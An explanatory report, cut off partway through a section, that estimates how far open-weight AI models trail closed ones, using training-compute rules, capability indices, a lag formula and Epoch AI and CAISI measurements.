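# Compute scaling and the capability gap between open and closed AI models

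## Open and closed models, and the compute behind them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open, while developers of closed models keep it on their own servers and sell access. The most capable models have mostly been closed, and open models have reached the same level some months later. Computing power at the leading closed developers is growing fast, and researchers disagree about whether this growth lengthens or shortens that delay.

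The delay before open models catch up with closed ones limits how long a company can charge for something nobody else offers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that a fixed level of capability is a poor basis for a lasting market advantage. Regulators and people who must prepare for misuse have the same months to act before a capability is outside any one company's control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an example from October 2026, when GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

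### What counts as open

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. Developers and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", a phrase that for AI models refers mainly to open weights, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

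The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more. Its Open Source AI Definition calls for the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

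The leading open-weight models fall short of this. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with a technical report and training infrastructure. It described how it had collected the training data but did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Licences also carry conditions. Very large operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot to run the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Vietnamese business site CafeF reported in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). A few projects go further towards full openness. The complete training configurations for LLM-jp-4, a pair of much smaller Japanese models, are online, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). For the question of delay, though, the weights matter most, because they are enough to run, alter and keep a capability.

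A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. The files of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires a server with around eight Nvidia data-centre cards, according to CafeF. A company or university could afford such a server, and others could rent one.

As of late 2026, the developers of closed models include OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing capacity of these four and Meta as five of the world's top frontier developers. Meta is harder to classify because it became known in this field for its open-weight Llama models, but by April 2026 it was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed and offer open versions "eventually", according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

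The developers of open models are mostly Chinese: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and Baidu. The French company Mistral also released the weights of its Large 4 in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

The labels "open" and "closed" fit models better than companies. In August 2026, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it offered a preview of its next model, Qwen4-Max, only by monthly subscription, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 as a paid service on November 23. It says it will publish the weights after finishing its safety work but has set no date, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka in *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Kimi K3.1 Pro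 launched as a closed model on October 23 and became open twelve days later, on November 4. Anyone measuring the delay between closed and open models has to choose which of those two dates to use.

### Training compute

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers.

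For pre-training there is a standard rule of thumb. If $N$ is the number of parameters that take part in processing each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens, then the training compute $F$ is roughly

$$F \approx 6 \times N \times D.$$

The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both inputs for one of the company's earlier models: 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. So

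$$F \approx 6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total, but only some are active for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compute depends on the active parameters and memory on the total. The two LLM-jp-4 models, for example, were both trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 8.59 billion parameters for every token, which by the rule comes to about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The other has 32.14 billion parameters but activates only 3.83 billion, for about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so it took less than half the compute despite being nearly four times as large. Total parameter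 counts, such as Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a model's training took.

The rule leaves out reinforcement learning and assumes that each active parameter is used once per token. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026), so a plain count of its parameters would understate its compute. The larger problem is that closed developers rarely disclose $N$ or $D$. Epoch AI estimates $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and ten times as much for OpenAI's closed o1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

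### What developers spend compute on

The training run that produces a finished model is a small part of what a developer pays for. Before that run, the developer pays for trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models it never releases. Afterward, it pays for inference, which means running the model for users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on serving users in 2024. These figures are approximate because they are based on investor documents that still contained projections for the last quarter. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users.

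Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separated spending on final training runs from spending on experiments. The final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

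Their method of converting FLOP into dollars implies that pre-training Kimi K2 would have cost between $4 million and $17 million, given the chips, prices and utilisation rates they assume for the Chinese companies. That range is a poor guide to what it costs a company to become able to train such a model.

This report distinguishes a model's training compute from its developer's compute budget, which covers experiments, training runs and serving users. A developer with ten times a rival's budget won't necessarily put ten times the compute into its next model, because it may use the difference to run experiments or serve a billion users. The two quantities can also diverge over time, and much of the evidence on closed developers' lead concerns only one of them.

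### One score from many tests

Researchers need a common scale to judge whether an open model has matched a closed one. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) work poorly over long periods. A hard benchmark can't distinguish between weak models, which all score near zero, and an easy one can't distinguish between strong models, which all score near 100%.

Item response theory, which was developed to compare students who had sat different exams, avoids this problem. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Each model $i$ has an unknown ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has an unknown difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty,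 the chance is one half. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce the whole table of results. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, provided that other models link their tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which appears often in the debate about the gap, works on the average score of each benchmark instead of on single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

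$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a rise from 140 to 150 ECI points lifts the expected score from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same rise lifts it from 25% to 72%. The same ten-point gain on the index therefore looks much larger on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML. The scale has no meaningful zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a gap of 20 points is the distance between those two models.

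A single capability score doesn't show how a model's strengths vary by field. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that tests work with images. An open model can likewise be close to the frontier in one field and well behind it in another.

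### What more compute buys

A scaling law is an observed regularity between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. In its simplest form, each tenfold rise in training compute buys a roughly similar step in capability. Ho and colleagues write it as

$$C = k \log F + b,$$

with $F$ for training compute, $k$ for the return on compute and $b$ for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated $k$ within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168 (with natural logarithms), so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on the paper's own scale. GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, which makes a tenfold rise worth a little over a third of the distance between them.

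In this formula, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Going from $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP therefore helps as much as going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$, though the second move takes a hundred times as many extra operations. Frontier developers have kept making these increases. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full GPT generation, which is two tenfold increases, and GPT-5 was the exception. The other term, $b$, rises as methods and data improve, so capability can grow without extra compute.

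The capability scores come from benchmark results alone, which supports the law. The fitting procedure did not use data on each model's compute, so it did not build in the straight line. The slope is much less certain. It is estimated from three families of four models each, and the estimates of $k$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so a tenfold rise in compute could add between about 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability.

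### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4 as a closed model in March 2023. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay calling open source the path forward for AI. That autumn OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, and within months several other laboratories had their own, including DeepSeek, which released R1 with open weights in January 2025. More Chinese companies then turned to open releases, including Baidu, which had previously been committed to closed models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 early in 2026 and then K3, whose weights came out on July 27. K3 ranked third on the tests of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape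 with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). By October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, and in November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier differ. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best ones at four months, and CAISI put the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, at about eight.

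## Three ways to measure the gap, and how compute turns into lag

Epoch AI and CAISI both measured the gap between open and closed models in months. Researchers also measure it in points on a capability scale, or by comparing the compute behind each side's best model. These measures can move in opposite directions, so a claim that "the gap is growing" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

### Score gap, lag and compute ratio

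On any date $t$, let $C_{\text{closed}}(t)$ be the highest score of any closed model released so far, and $C_{\text{open}}(t)$ the highest score of any open-weight model. The score gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{score gap}(t) = C_{\text{closed}}(t) - C_{\text{open}}(t)$$

The lag is a length of time. It runs from the day a closed model first reached the score that the best open model has today:

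$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \big(\text{first date on which a closed model scored at least } C_{\text{open}}(t)\big)$$

The compute ratio $R$ is the training compute of the leading closed model divided by that of the leading open model at the same date. If the closed model took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the open one took $5 \times 10^{24}$, $R$ is 10.

This backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. A company protecting its lead or a regulator facing a deadline would rather know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until open models have caught up.

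The two lags can differ a great deal on the same day. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 139.9. The first closed model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.8 and had come out about a month earlier, so the backward-looking lag was about one month. But no open model in Epoch AI's table reached o1's score until an updated version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out on July 25, so the forward-looking lag on the day of R1's release was six months. The two lags are equal when the delay is steady, but the forward-looking lag is longer when the delay is growing.

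Scores carry statistical error, so the lag also depends on what counts as a match. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark results many times, recomputed the scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the older leader's, the average was six months. The score gap, which doesn't depend on a matching rule, averaged 8 points.

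If the frontier rises at a steady rate, the score gap equals the lag multiplied by that rate, which gives a rough check on these figures. With a gap of 8 points, a four-month lag implies that the frontier rises 24 points a year, and a six-month lag implies 16. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose at about 13 points a year. The six-month figure fits better, which suggests that the 5% rule somewhat understates how far open models lag.

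The same table shows the score gap and the lag moving in opposite directions:

| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Score gap | First closed model at the open model's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B (125.7) | GPT-4o (128.9) | 3 points | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.0) | 15 months |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 8 points | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (153.5) | 5 months |

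Over those two years the score gap more than doubled, but the lag fell by two thirds because the frontier sped up. The best closed score rose by about 3 points in the fifteen months after GPT-4 and by about 6 points in the five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's error range for each of these models spans seven points or more, so the table illustrates how the measures can diverge but is weak evidence about the trend.

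### From compute to lag

A simple model connects the three measures. It starts from the scaling law of the previous section, in which capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the model multiplies the two together. If $F$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, effective compute is $E = A \times F$, and

$$C = k \ln E + \text{constant}.$$

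Suppose the closed leader's training compute grows at a steady rate $g$ and algorithmic efficiency at a steady rate $a$. These are logarithmic rates: compute that grows fivefold a year has $g = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and efficiency that triples each year has $a = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Together they multiply effective compute by fifteen each year, and the rates add up to $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$. The leader's effective compute is then

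$$E_{\text{closed}}(t) = E_0\, e^{(g+a)t}.$$

The open developer has $1/R$ of the leader's training compute. It has access to the same algorithms, and it may also have an efficiency edge $s$ that the leader lacks, for instance because it trains on the leader's outputs. If $s$ is 1 the two sides are equally efficient, and if $s$ is 2 the open developer needs half the compute for the same result. So

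$$E_{\text{open}}(t) = \frac{s}{R}\, E_{\text{closed}}(t).$$

The score gap follows at once, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{score gap} = k \ln\frac{R}{s}$$

To find the lag, go back to the date when the leader had as much effective compute as the open developer has now. Over a period of length "lag", the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of $e^{(g+a)\,\text{lag}}$, and this factor has to equal $R/s$. Taking logarithms gives

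$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln(R/s)}{g+a}.$$

The lag is the distance between open and closed models divided by the speed at which the leader covered it. The score gap measures only the distance, so one measure can grow while the other shrinks.

### What the formula implies

Suppose frontier compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. These are round, illustrative numbers, close to the 5x and 2.8x that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, took from earlier trends. With a tenfold compute ratio and no efficiency edge, the lag is

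$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 15} = \frac{2.30}{2.71} = 0.85 \text{ years} \approx 10.2 \text{ months}.$$

The table varies one thing at a time from this starting point. Its score gaps use Ho and colleagues' estimate of $k$ (0.168). On the scale used, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart.

| Case | $R/s$ | Lag (months) | Score gap (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: $R = 10$, $s = 1$ | 10 | 10.2 | 0.39 |
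| Open developer 4 times as efficient | 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| Open developer 1.6 times as efficient | 6.3 | 8.1 | 0.31 |
| One year later, if open compute grows 3x | 16.7 | 12.5 | 0.47 |
| One year later, if open compute grows 8x | 6.3 | 8.1 | 0.31 |
| Shared algorithms improve 6x a year | 10 | 8.1 | 0.39 |
| Compute grows 10x a year on both sides | 10 | 8.1 | 0.39 |

Solving the formula for $s$ gives the efficiency edge implied by a measured lag. If $R$ is 10, a lag of four months implies an $s$ of about 4, and a lag of eight months implies about 1.6. Epoch AI's and CAISI's lag estimates therefore also differ in how much they imply open developers gain from copying and from using compute efficiently. But any error in the other inputs also changes the implied $s$. If the true compute ratio were 5, a four-month lag would imply an $s$ of only 2.

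How the lag changes depends on whose compute grows faster. If frontier compute grows 5x a year and open developers' compute grows 3x, $R$ rises by two thirds each year and the lag lengthens by about 2.3 months a year. If open developers' compute instead grows 8x a year, the lag shortens by about 2.1 months a year. If both grow at the same rate, the lag stays constant.

Faster algorithmic progress that everyone shares shortens the lag without changing the score gap, because the leader covers the same difference in capability in less time. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year instead of 3x, the lag falls from 10.2 to 8.1 months. Raising compute growth to 10x a year on both sides has the same effect. But if compute grew only 2x a year on both sides, with $R$ still at 10, the lag would grow to about 15 months.

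Fast growth in frontier compute is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a longer lag. Scaling lengthens the lag only if it raises $R$ or if open developers lose some of their efficiency edge.

Even when $R$ rises, the backward-looking lag may not grow right away. Suppose closed developers suddenly go from growing their compute 5x a year to 10x, while open developers stay at 5x. The score gap starts to widen immediately, and the forward-looking lag starts growing by about 3 months a year. But for the next ten months, each new open model matches a closed model from before the acceleration, so the backward-looking lag stays at 10.2 months. It then grows by about 2.4 months a year. The backward-looking lag could therefore be steady in 2026 even if the compute ratio began to rise in 2025, and the score gap would show the change sooner.

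### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models raise capability in jumps. The lag at R1's release was one month largely because o1 had only just come out. Compute is also a poor predictor of how any two models compare. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 of February 2025 used about a hundred times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 but scored slightly lower, at 139.2. GPT-4.5 used roughly six times as much as GPT-5 and scored 12 points less, though Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

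In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI suggested two reasons for such cases. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and developers were then working out how to train reasoning models, which raised efficiency far more than most innovations do. During such a shift, $s$ can change by as much as $R$. The formula is more useful for averages over a year or two, because good and bad training runs then partly cancel out.

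The compute ratio also refers to training compute, so a tenfold difference in compute budgets need not make $R$ equal to 10.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguished two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the yearly improvement in what a developer can achieve with a fixed budget. Smaller developers gain from the access effect, but the largest ones gain from the performance effect at the same time. If all developers have equal access to the improvements, the largest therefore stay ahead and keep discovering new capabilities first, unless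 performance hits a ceiling.

That conclusion about the score gap agrees with the formula, in which $a$ affects the lag but not the score gap. Epoch AI applied the same logic to present-day developers, arguing that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick. So only one-sided gains count towards $s$.

One-sided gains can favour the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues expected large developers to keep some of their advances to themselves, which would push $s$ below 1. A delay in the spread of methods has the same effect. If open developers build each improvement into a model three months after the leader does, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, their algorithms are about 24% less efficient. The lag rises by only 1.2 months, from 10.2 to 11.4, because the open developer's compute keeps growing during the delay. Some innovations also save more compute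 in larger training runs, as Epoch AI noted, so the same published method can be worth more to the developer with more chips.

Finally, the formula treats capability as one number. An open developer could be four times as efficient as the leader at coding, where it has concentrated its training data, and no more efficient at anything else. With $R$ at 10, it would trail by 4 months in coding and by 10 months in other fields. A single index would put the lag somewhere in between, depending on how many coding tests it contains.

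### Diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argue that a compute advantage matters less and less as models improve, however large it becomes. They make a deliberately extreme comparison between two developers. One increases its training spending 3.6-fold every year, while the other, whose models they call "meek", always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips, which improve 1.4-fold a year, and from better algorithms, which improve 2.8-fold a year.

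They measured performance by loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss falls as effective compute grows, but never below a floor:

$$\ell = 1070\, E^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels out when one subtracts the frontier model's loss from the meek model's:

$$\Delta \ell = 1070 \left( E_{\text{meek}}^{-0.155} - E_{\text{frontier}}^{-0.155} \right)$$

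The difference begins at zero because the two developers start with equal budgets, and it rises as the frontier developer pulls ahead. It eventually shrinks because both terms approach zero as effective compute grows. With these inputs and a starting point of $10^{20}$ FLOP, the difference peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. Under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes at about ten years.

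The lag in this scenario never stops growing. The compute ratio rises 3.6-fold every year while the frontier's effective compute rises 14-fold, so by the formula the meek model falls another $\ln 3.6 / \ln 14 \approx 0.48$ years behind each year. After ten years it matches a frontier model nearly five years old, even though the difference in loss has more than halved since its peak.

This is possible because the lag formula doesn't depend on logarithmic returns. Its last step compares two amounts of effective compute, so any measure that keeps improving with effective compute, however slowly, gives the same dates. Diminishing returns change the score gap, and therefore how much a lag of a given number of months matters. They affect the measured lag only near a ceiling, where scores are too close together to distinguish new models from old ones. Under a matching rule like Epoch AI's, open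 models would then count as having caught up.

Open developers are also much better off than the meek developer because their budgets grow. If $R$ stayed at 10, the difference in loss would shrink from the start.

Gundlach and colleagues offered several reasons to think that as models converge in loss, they also converge in usefulness. They fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that a meek model's score would fall behind and then catch up. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak loss difference of 0.20 and about 220 tokens, the length of a long paragraph, after twenty years. Real observers would need more, but on this measure the models remain easier to tell apart than "convergence" suggests.

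Their data on actual models are mixed. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, moved close to the best score at any price. But this is evidence about the cost of running a model, which falls for many reasons besides cheaper training. When they compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the difference looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

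They also named cases that their argument may not cover. It assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn from. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in skill. For example, only a small share of text involves arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text.

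### Small errors and long tasks

Long tasks are the hardest case for the claim that small differences in loss hardly matter. Writing a program or investigating a fault can take hundreds of steps, and one mistake may ruin the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works through the arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The longest task that it completes at least half the time has

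$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

steps. At 90% accuracy per step, that is between 6 and 7 steps. At 99% it is 69, at 99.5% it is 138 and at 99.9% it is 693. On a test of single steps, models with 99% and 99.5% accuracy look almost identical, but one can handle tasks twice as long as the other.

The formula assumes constant, independent accuracy, which is a strong assumption. A model that corrects its own mistakes will get further than the formula predicts, and one whose early mistakes lead to more mistakes will get less far. But as long as a single uncorrected error can make a task fail, the ratio between two models' error rates is still the important comparison near perfect accuracy, and the difference between their scores obscures it.

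Gundlach and colleagues had looked at multi-step tasks themselves, by requiring two or five correct MMLU answers in a row. The more answers a task required, the longer the frontier model kept its advantage. The peak advantage was smaller, but this was partly an artefact of their fitted curve, which levels off at 80% accuracy. At that accuracy, even the best model would get five answers in a row right only about a third of the time.

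*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by the same three researchers and two colleagues, keeps the argument about loss and examines which other measures behave the same way. It calls a measure "meek" if the difference between two developers eventually vanishes even though their effective compute grows at different exponential rates, and "mighty" if the difference persists. Every measure with an upper limit is meek. For example, a test score can't exceed 100%, so once the leader is close to 100%, the follower can only gain on it. A measure without an upper limit is generally meek only if it rises more slowly than $\ln \ln E$, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute, which rises extremely slowly. A capability scale that rises with $\ln E$, like the one behind the lag formula, is mighty.

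Both kinds of measure can reflect the same underlying skill. Fogelson and colleagues showed that a model's error rate on a test is roughly proportional to its loss above the floor. With the scaling exponent of 0.155, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. The length of the tasks a model can handle is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so doubling that length also takes about 90 times the compute.

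With the same exponent, a tenfold advantage in effective compute cuts the error rate by about 30% and lengthens the tasks a model can complete by about 43%. If the follower can complete tasks of 7 steps, the leader can complete tasks of 10. Some years later, with the same tenfold advantage, the follower can complete 700 steps and the leader 1,000. The lag hasn't changed, but the difference in error rates has almost disappeared, and the difference in task length has grown a hundredfold, from 3 steps to 300.

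To illustrate this with real data, they used the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They imagined a meek model that started level with GPT-4 and then followed the same trend more slowly. The difference in time horizon kept growing, but the difference in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours grew and then closed, first on the shortest tasks. They describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

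Which measure matters depends on the use. Chess programs may keep improving against each other indefinitely, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players does not need a stronger program. Similarly, a programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours mainly needs it to be reliable for that long, and cheaper models will eventually be good enough. But a programmer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep finding the most expensive model better.

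Convergence can also take a long time to begin. Fogelson and colleagues point out that on every meek measure where a difference appears, it first grows and only later shrinks, so a widening score gap today is compatible with eventual convergence. For some dangerous capabilities, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, most of the harm may come from crossing a fixed threshold. The date when the first open model crosses that threshold is then what matters, regardless of how far ahead the closed models are by that time.

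## The trend on combined capability indices

Most published lags come from three combined indices: the ECI, CAISI's scores, and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. For open models released in 2026, published lags range from just over one month to eight months. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### Epoch AI's estimates

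In November 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI reported that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Llama 3.1 405B had matched GPT-4 sixteen months after GPT-4 came out, and it now scores two points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that Llama took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, so Meta caught up by using almost twice the compute rather than by training more efficiently.

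The gap was also wide on individual tests at that time. In figures that Epoch AI last updated in February 2025, OpenAI's o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

The first estimate on the ECI, from October 2025, was much lower. Epoch AI plotted the best open and best closed scores since January 2023 as two lines and averaged the time lag between them across score levels. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch AI reported this as "3 months" in the headline. The gap in scores averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

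The gap fell from a year to three months partly because Epoch AI used a generous rule, which counts an open model as caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, so under this rule the gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. If a match requires an equal or higher score, Llama was at least two months behind, because GPT-4o, released in May, scored higher. Llama's lag can therefore be sixteen months, two months or zero, depending on which closed model one compares it with.

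Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, described in the previous section, put the score gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The average lag was four months under the 5% rule and six months under the strict rule, which requires a higher score outright.

Kimi K2.6 shows where those two months come from. It was the best open model in Epoch AI's table on May 1, 2026, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to outscore it was Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, so the lag on May 1 was 5.4 months under the strict rule. But K2.6 trailed Gemini 3 Pro and the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, by less than three points, and the error range of each score spans more than ten points. If K2.6 beat both of them in at least one resample out of twenty, which seems likely, the 5% rule treats them as matched. The lag is then 2.8 months, counted from February 5, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3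 Codex took the lead.

Noisier scores shorten the lag that the 5% rule produces. Four months is therefore near the low end of the range consistent with the data, and six months is a better central estimate.

Data from a longer period are consistent with the previous section's rough check. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes 6.9 months. At 15 points a year, it would take 6.4 months.

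The October figures are less consistent with each other. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, and more than half of Epoch AI's averaging period came before reasoning models. A seven-point gap equals six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one, both well above the 3.5 months that Epoch AI reported. The generous matching rule probably explains much of the difference.

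Epoch AI described the May gap as slightly larger than October's, but that difference is not a safe basis for inferring a trend.

The May interval for the score gap, 7 to 11 points, lies entirely inside the October interval of 0 to 14. One estimate averages over score levels and the other over days. Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results arrive. Between the two editions, Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6 while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the difference between them shrank from 15 points to 9, though neither model changed. That revision is almost as large as the gap Epoch AI is trying to measure.

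Each estimate also has a known bias. In October, Epoch AI had not yet scored some of the newest open models, which made the latest gap look too large. In May, it warned that the gap could be larger than estimated, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open models contained no newer general estimate. Its October 2026 figure of six to seven months covers only cyber skills.

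### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI compares countries, but in practice this is close to comparing open models with closed ones. The Chinese models it reported as lagging in 2026 had open weights, and the leading American models were closed.

In the evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, CAISI gave it a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. On this scale, 200 points correspond to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

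$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5.$$

If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time.

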